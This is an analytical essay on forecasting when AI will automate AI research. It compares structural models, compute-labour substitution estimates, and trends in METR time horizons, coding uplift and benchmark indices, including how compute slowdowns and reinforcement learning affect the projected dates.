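There is little evidence about $v$, and it conflicts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the speed of automation from time horizons, using the spread of human completion times in METR's test tasks. In its central case, the time horizon doubles every 131 days, and each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, AI would go from automating 40% of the work to more than 99% in 1.6 years. Kwa's range gives much later dates because it consists of educated guesses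 about real research, where tasks are messier than those METR uses to measure time horizons. This messiness is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much slower real automation will be.

Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and puts little weight on its exact date. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. That seems too strong. Within the model, a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty, which the model samples independently. But the two could easily occur together, since research whose next steps are hard to find may also be hard to automate.

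### Thirty-three parameters

The AI Futures Project's full model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in Kwa's. Many of the extra parameters describe research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, research speeds up as AI automates coding, then speeds up again as AI becomes better than people at choosing what to try. Including research taste allows the model to forecast progress beyond the Automated Coder to superintelligence, a stage Kwa deliberately left out.

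The extra detail makes the forecast depend on quantities that nobody can measure well. One of them is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. METR reports that changing this factor can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified example shows why this has such a large effect. Suppose an Automated Coder is 20 doublings away and the next doubling takes five months. If every doubling takes the same time, the wait is 100 months, or a little over eight years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the wait is 44 months, and even an infinite number of doublings would take only 50 months. If each takes 10% longer, the wait is almost 24 years. A few years of data can hardly distinguish between these cases, because the first two or three doublings take about as long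 in all of them.

The forecasters have a theoretical reason to expect the doublings to get easier. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen under steady exponential growth. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, assuming steady growth instead moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

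Kwa responded by dropping the time horizon and assuming 5x annual growth in software efficiency. This gives steadier results, but partly because it fixes in advance whether progress will accelerate by itself, which the larger model leaves open. The range of dates no longer reflects that uncertainty, even though it still exists.

Changing a model's structure can shift its forecast as much as changing its parameters. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, the date for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031 at the median settings. About two of those five years came from giving early automation a smaller effect, partly because the old model hadn't properly accounted for diminishing returns to software research. Accounting for the compute that experiments need added another year, and projecting slower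 growth in compute and staff added one more. Only about a year came from revised parameters, mostly those for the time horizon. The date moved largely because the forecasters had found mistakes in their own model, as very little had happened in the world to justify a five-year delay.

Both forecasters overrode their models. Eli Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered errors and data shortages, and Kokotajlo added a year. These corrections are fairly modest for a model whose forecast had just moved by five years.

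### Does compute limit research?

These models also differ on what happens when AI makes research labour plentiful but computing power remains scarce. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, some would run better-designed experiments and others would wait to use the chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written here as $\varepsilon$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research effort $F$ with equal weights on compute and labour is

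$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, C^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, L^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}}.$$

If the elasticity is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can make up for a lack of chips without limit. If it is below one, they are complements, and fixed compute sets a ceiling. The table starts with one unit of each input and increases only labour.

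| Elasticity $\varepsilon$ | Effort with 100x labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.87 | 6.8x | about 100x |
| 1 | 10x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35x | no limit |

Kwa uses an elasticity of 1. The AI Futures Project's central value is about 0.87, because its forecasters find it implausible that unlimited compute with a fixed workforce would produce unlimited progress. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible. The two values give similar results until one input has grown far more than the other.

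Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should buy much more compute per employee. The strength of that response gives the elasticity. They estimated it at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy substitutes.

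They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, so progress depends on how many such experiments a company can afford. Each experiment has become more expensive as the models have grown, even though a unit of compute has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

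Whether AI progress could accelerate by itself with a fixed stock of chips depends on whether the figure is 2.58 or zero. If the inputs are substitutes, it could, as long as better software adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. If they are complements, extra labour soon stops helping. Progress could then explode only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers could have caused the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

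The data cannot settle whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for research, so the paper takes a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applies that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and the authors warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements, though too close to it to say that the inputs are complements.

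Karthik Tadepalli's later *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this problem out. It holds chips and human researchers fixed and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, ignoring what their experiments would use. Progress then accelerates by itself if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles the work that AI can do per chip. In the central case, the first condition holds easily and the second barely holds, with each doubling of effort making AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Both hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations. That result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower the 49%.

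The dispute matters less for the date of near-complete automation than for an explosion with a fixed number of chips, because compute is growing too. In Kwa's simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, the compute available per human or AI researcher stays about the same as today. It falls in the faster simulations, so a bottleneck would mostly delay the earliest dates. The exception is Whitfill and Wu's second case. If progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, and those models grow as fast as the compute for research, then companies can never run more of these experiments, and neither additional chips nor millions of AI researchers would bring the date much closer.

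## Forecasting from capability trends

Structural forecasts depend on several quantities that nobody can measure, such as how quickly effective compute turns into automated work. Trend extrapolation does not require estimates of them.

The forecaster starts by choosing an indicator with several years of comparable readings, then decides which years to fit and what shape of curve to use. The next choice is the level that will count as arrival. After extending the curve to that level, the forecaster should state an error that covers these choices as well as the scatter of the data. If the indicator $X$ doubles every $T_d$ months, the wait is

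$$T_d \times \log_2\frac{X_{\text{arrival}}}{X_{\text{now}}}.$$

Doubling the arrival level therefore adds only one doubling time to the wait, but a 50% longer doubling time makes the whole wait 50% longer.

### How METR measures time horizon

The best-known indicator is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. A much longer one, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips, takes about eight hours.

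METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

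Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that a human completes in time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do rather than how long it works, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, some of which the AI solves much more reliably than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about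 a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some attempts but not others.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line on a logarithmic axis. In the original fit, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the horizons together and leave the slope roughly unchanged.

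### Dating a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because new employees often take about that long to start being useful, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a new employee does. In 2025, their central estimate for when AI would reach this horizon was mid-2029.

By spring 2026 the leading models were much closer. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Sixteen hours is therefore a reasonable but rough starting value for that model. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes $\log_2(167/16)$, or 3.4 doublings. How long those doublings take depends on which years the forecaster uses to fit the trend. In January 2026, when METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228, it published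 doubling times for three periods.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 months | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 14.5 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 10 months | February 2027 |

The dates differ by a year although the indicator, the starting value and the arrival level are the same. A short window gives more weight to the current pace but contains few models. METR gives no interval for the fit since 2024. For the fit since 2023, the 95% interval is 107 to 161 days, which gives a wait of 12 to 18 months. Whether the faster pace will last depends on what caused it, which cannot be determined from the fit.

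The starting value adds more error. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a handful of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the post-2023 rate. If this error is independent of the error in the slope, combining them gives a date of June 2027, give or take about six months. That range assumes the forecaster has chosen the right window, curve and arrival level.

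### When the test runs out

Every benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that models score too high for it to measure further progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a general-knowledge test published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and since 2024 leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can hardly go higher. Anyone who extended the trend in scores from 2023 would have forecast scores that were impossible on the test.

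The time horizon saturates differently. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the test can't show where its ability stops, so the upper end of the interval rises sharply. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. At the post-2023 rate, the gap between 8 and 20 hours equals almost six months of progress. A sudden jump above the trend line, like the one Opus 4.6 seemed to make, could therefore be either real acceleration or noise.

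Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. Even in the enlarged set, METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, already described that set as nearly saturated.

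METR replaced it in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

These figures allow a rough check on the dates in the table. From 16 hours in April, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in late December at the long-run rate, or in late September at the post-2023 rate. A 40-hour reading published on 20 November fits the post-2023 rate better. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes another 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months at 3.6 months each, which gives a date no later than early July 2027. This is close to the table's June 2027, but the comparison is loose because the new tasks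 are different and the human times for most of them are estimates.

### A scale without hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a single benchmark can only distinguish between models that score in the middle of its range. Two models that both score 0%, or both score 100%, may be far apart in capability. But if some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a harder one, their results show how much harder the second one is, so the analyst can place both benchmarks on the same scale.

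The method is called item response theory, and psychologists use it to compare people who have taken different exams. In its simplest form, the chance that model $i$ succeeds on item $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The analyst finds the values that best match all the scores at once. Time horizon uses almost the same equation, except that the logarithm of human time takes the place of the estimated difficulty.

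ECI can therefore include tests for which nobody has timed a human, but its units have no meaning outside the scale. At the August 2026 level of 161 points and a rate of 15 points a year, the index would reach 191 in August 2028, but nobody knows whether a model with 191 points could replace a software engineer. The index is better for showing whether progress is speeding up than for dating a milestone, unless the forecaster links it to something else. The AI Futures Project, for instance, assumes each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of ECI points, so it can show its structural model's forecasts on this scale.

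### Extrapolating coding uplift

Coding uplift has a clearer link to the milestone, because an AI that does all the coding should speed engineers up by a large factor, and a forecaster can at least reason about how large. Kokotajlo's 21-month forecast for the AI Futures Project uses only three numbers: a current uplift $u$ of 2x, a doubling time of five months for $u - 1$, and a required uplift of 20x.

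The required uplift affects the wait only slightly, and much less than the current uplift does. The group's full model implies an uplift of 32x at the Automated Coder in the median case, and using that figure instead of 20x adds less than four months.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Wait if $u-1$ doubles every 5 months | Date | Wait if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
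| 1.2x | Top of METR's measured range | 33 months | May 2029 | 23 months |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt's estimate for all AI R&D labour | 24 months | August 2028 | 17 months |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 | 15 months |
| 4x | Average in Anthropic's staff survey | 13 months | September 2027 | 9 months |

The method is most sensitive to small errors when uplift is close to one. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.04x, the wait at the slower rate is over 44 months. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x would be hard to notice in an ordinary working week, but it moves the forecast date by almost a year.

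The doubling time is uncertain too. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so $u - 1$ grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later answers, was above Anthropic's long-term ECI trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower. The two surveys are hard to compare because the early figure is a median from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. The surveys give a usable growth rate if employees always exaggerate by the same factor, but nobody has checked whether they do.

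Experiments could replace these impressions, but they have become harder to run. METR used to randomly choose which tasks developers could use AI on. Its *Progress Report* explains that some developers then refused to take part, or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, which made the measured uplift too low. Many also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure of their output.

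METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone an AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

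This compares two models, so the forecaster still has to know how much the older one sped people up. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast, and $u - 1$ went through 1.8 doublings. If Opus 4.6 made them only 1.2 times as fast, the same result implies 2.5 doublings. The pilot also used a single task whose result a computer can measure, which is the kind of work AI does best.

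### Clean tasks and messy work

Nearly all of the trend data come from tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check. Real jobs depend on other people, unwritten background knowledge and goals that change. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent is working. For tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both kinds. Kwa and colleagues also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. METR bases its task lengths mostly on contractors' times, so a one-month horizon might equal only a few days of an experienced employee's work.

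METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their absolute lengths differed greatly.

METR's November update tested judgement more directly. One task was to design a new AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

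In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

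The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. If real work always lags by a factor of 33, or five doublings, the chart's slope is still right, but at the post-2023 rate a milestone that needs real work arrives about 22 months later than the chart implies. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the forecaster also needs a longer doubling time, and the delay is longer for more distant milestones.

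Naam's ratios are probably less certain than they look. Naam estimated METR horizons for recent models from their ECI scores, including in the range where METR's own tests had stopped giving reliable readings. The growth rate is also based on only four months of data from one company. The direction of the gap is better supported. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. ECI also seems to overstate performance on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

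### What level counts as arrival?

A month is a round figure, and other choices are just as defensible. Using a working year of 2,000 hours instead of a working month requires 3.6 more doublings, which adds 15 months at the post-2023 rate. The AI Futures Project now prefers uplift partly because it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

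The required success rate matters about as much. Few companies would hand over a month of work to a system that fails half the time. In 2025 a model's 80% horizon was typically four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values from METR's data:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
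| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed. The intervals are wide enough for this to be noise, but a forecaster watching only the headline 50% figure would have missed the difference. If both horizons double every 130.8 days from their Opus 4.6 values, the 50% horizon reaches 167 hours in June 2027 and the 80% horizon in September 2028. METR does not try to measure a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

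### Straight lines and faster curves

Forecasters usually assume exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and METR had evidence for it. In its March 2025 data, an exponential curve fitted better than a linear one or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

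Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated the comparison a year later with eight curves and four indicators: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted later models, then added a data point and repeated the process.

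For every indicator but one, curves that allow for acceleration fitted better than a single straight line. Two separate lines fitted best, one for the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024 and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the analysis could not establish a single growth rate. The exception was WeirdML, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted best.

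This is good evidence that progress on coding and mathematics sped up, but much weaker evidence about which curve to extend for two years or more. Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead. Over six months, a hyperbola and a pair of straight lines can give nearly the same forecast, even though the hyperbola later goes to infinity.

The vertical axis is also a problem, because exponential growth in the time horizon means steady progress only if each tenfold increase in task length is equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people, instead of assuming a straight-line relationship. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take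 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the fast growth in the post-2023 fit may therefore come from the scale rather than from faster progress, so its June 2027 date may be slightly early. Outside that stretch, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so the problem should affect later readings less. That finding covers only the task lengths Nguyen and Fithian could test, and a 167-hour task is much longer.

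### Tasks AI cannot yet do

A trend needs several readings above zero, so extrapolation is of little use for tasks that AI cannot do at all. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is therefore a poor guide to transformative AI, since most of AI's future economic value will come from such tasks. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepts that extrapolation is often the better method once AI has reached some minimal competence.

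Past forecasts illustrate the problem. In a 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers might take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only do what a programmer could spell out in advance, which deep learning soon disproved. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do that omitted programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. A forecaster who extrapolated from that table would have predicted better versions of 2016's AI and missed most of what people used AI for in 2025.

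Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which proves that a system with its resources can do every task a person can. By his estimate, the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Developers had already used more than that in training runs. On most tasks they also had as much data as a person sees, but they lacked an equally good learning algorithm.

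Evolution used at most $10^{45}$ FLOP to find that algorithm, a ceiling Erdil takes from thermodynamics. He estimates that people had already used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ FLOP in their own search, and assumes that the total required is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between that amount and the ceiling. If the amount used grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the search will cover three more orders of magnitude. Starting from $10^{30}$, that is three of the 15 remaining, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

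The argument against extrapolation is stronger than the estimate that replaces it. The 20% depends almost entirely on the ceiling and the even spread below it, and there is little evidence for either. Lowering the ceiling to $10^{40}$ would raise the chance to 30%, while starting the search at $10^{26}$ would lower it to 16%. The calculation is the same kind as Cotra's evolution anchor. A forecaster could reasonably use the estimate to avoid ruling out early dates, but not to choose between 2028 and 2035.

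One test of the argument is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment at launch, while leading AI models scored under 1%. Someone who assumed a gain of one percentage point a year would have expected AI to take about a century to reach 100%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% eight months later, in November, a result that the foundation verified and that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the standard setup gives a fairer comparison with March. On that setup Astra scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Those scores are also far above the one-point-a-year forecast.

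Erdil was right that a score near zero is very weak evidence of how long AI will need to do well on a test. The brain-based method would not have predicted the date either, since it implies only that success was possible. Item response theory explains why the rise was so sudden. It treats the score as an S-shaped function of ability, so ability can grow steadily for years while the score stays near zero, and then a further gain of similar size takes the score most of the way to 100%. A forecaster who tracks ability can predict that the middle of the curve will be steep. But when every model scores close to zero, the data do not show how difficult the test is, so they cannot show when the rise will start.

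A computer can check whether a player has succeeded at ARC-AGI-3, which isn't true of much real work. This makes it far easier for developers to train AI by trial and error on such problems than on choosing a research direction or designing a useful evaluation. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks are no reason to expect decades of failure, but the eight months that ARC-AGI-3 lasted are not a good estimate of how long AI will take to succeed at them.

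## What happens to a trend when its inputs change pace

A forecaster can extend a trend in capability without knowing what caused it, as long as the causes keep growing at the same rate. They roughly did from 2019 to 2025, when METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months and OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training grew at a nearly constant rate. A trend fitted to those years will give dates that are too early if a shortage of chips, power or money slows the growth of compute, and too late if a new training method or AI assistance speeds up research.

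### Linking the time horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how far the trend should bend when compute growth changes. Suppose the time horizon $Y$ is a power function of effective compute,

$$Y = k\,(AC)^{\gamma},$$

where $C$ is training compute, $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms and $k$ is a constant. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, four times as much effective compute would double the horizon. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add up:

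$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A).$$

Each $g$ is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so a quantity that grows 4x a year has a $g$ of $\ln 4$.

The paper then assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, and that new ideas get harder to find:

$$g_A \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments, $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the difficulty rises. More experiments raise $g_A$, but every past improvement lowers it. The rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$, or $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. If algorithms improved faster than this, the bottom would outgrow the top and progress would slow. With compute growing as fast as it has, half of any gap between $g_A$ and this settled rate closes within months.

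If companies also split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both parts grow at the same rate $g$, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

Everything in front of the final $g$ is constant, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. If growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI, which makes the multiplier 0.885. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon grows by a factor of $4^{0.885}$, or 3.4, a year and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR observed. If compute growth fell to 2x a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every 13.6 months.

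### The test on Llama and Qwen

The historical trend can't confirm this model, because any two quantities that grow exponentially keep a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If the horizon is a power function of effective compute, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

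They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation remaining after the differences in starting level.

The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little data for its size. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have given the same training result, $R^2$ rose to 0.949.

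This is fairly good evidence that $\gamma$ is stable over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but two families are a small sample, and a curve with diminishing returns fit slightly better, with an $R^2$ of 0.972. The evidence also does not test whether experimental compute determines algorithmic progress, and by the figures above, almost half of compute's effect on the horizon comes through algorithmic progress.

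### How long the delays could be

The paper based its estimates of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028, then more slowly. This moves the projected date for a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the projected date is seven years later than under simple extrapolation.

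The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 months to 28. Each remaining doubling then takes 21 months longer, so a milestone two doublings away is delayed by three and a half years, and one four doublings away by seven years. In 2025 the 80% horizon was at least two doublings behind the 50% horizon.

Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues used the better-fitting curve, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% rose from two years to seven. They describe the main forecast as illustrative. The gap between the two results shows how much that forecast depends on a slight bend in 30 data points.

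It also depends on one company's plans from 2025. The headline in The Information referred to a $350 billion computing cost. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, disclosed in November 2026, suggest that the industry's ambitions have since grown. Higher spending may not prevent a slowdown, though, because the model's forecast depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much there is. A company that spends more in 2027 has to find even more money in 2029 to keep growing at the same rate. The newer commitments are therefore a better reason to forecast a later slowdown than to forecast none.

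### The assumption about research labour

The proportional result holds only if compute for experiments is the main limit on algorithmic progress, so that extra researchers, whether human or AI, make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without more chips. They consider the forecast valid only until such a feedback loop begins.

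An appendix adds human researchers to the model and gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6x a year. If that continues, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding researchers barely changes the forecast.

AI labour could substantially change the forecast of a delay until 2033. With the appendix's numbers, research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year to make up for a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x a year. No company could hire people that fast for long, but the useful work done by AI might grow at that rate for a few years. The forecast therefore applies mainly if AI gives little help with AI research, or if that help is wasted for lack of experiments.

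### Why progress sped up after 2023

So far the time horizon has grown faster than the seven-month trend. METR's fits since 2023 and since 2024 give doubling times of about 131 and 89 days. In the proportional model, compute would have to grow about 9x a year to produce the 131-day doubling time and 25x a year to produce the 89-day one. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows 5x a year, which would give a doubling time of about 178 days. Growth in compute is therefore not enough to explain the speedup, although some of the speedup may come from the way METR's scale treats tasks of different lengths.

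Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause. In this stage of training, a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers greatly expanded it in 2024 to build reasoning models. Because they had previously used little compute for it, they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute.

That kind of growth cannot last. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute and the total grows 5x a year. If the developer increases reinforcement learning compute 50-fold a year, it will take up the entire budget after two years, and from then on it can grow no faster than the total. If this were the whole explanation, capability would end up on a higher line with roughly the old slope, and a forecaster who extended the steep part would predict dates that were too early.

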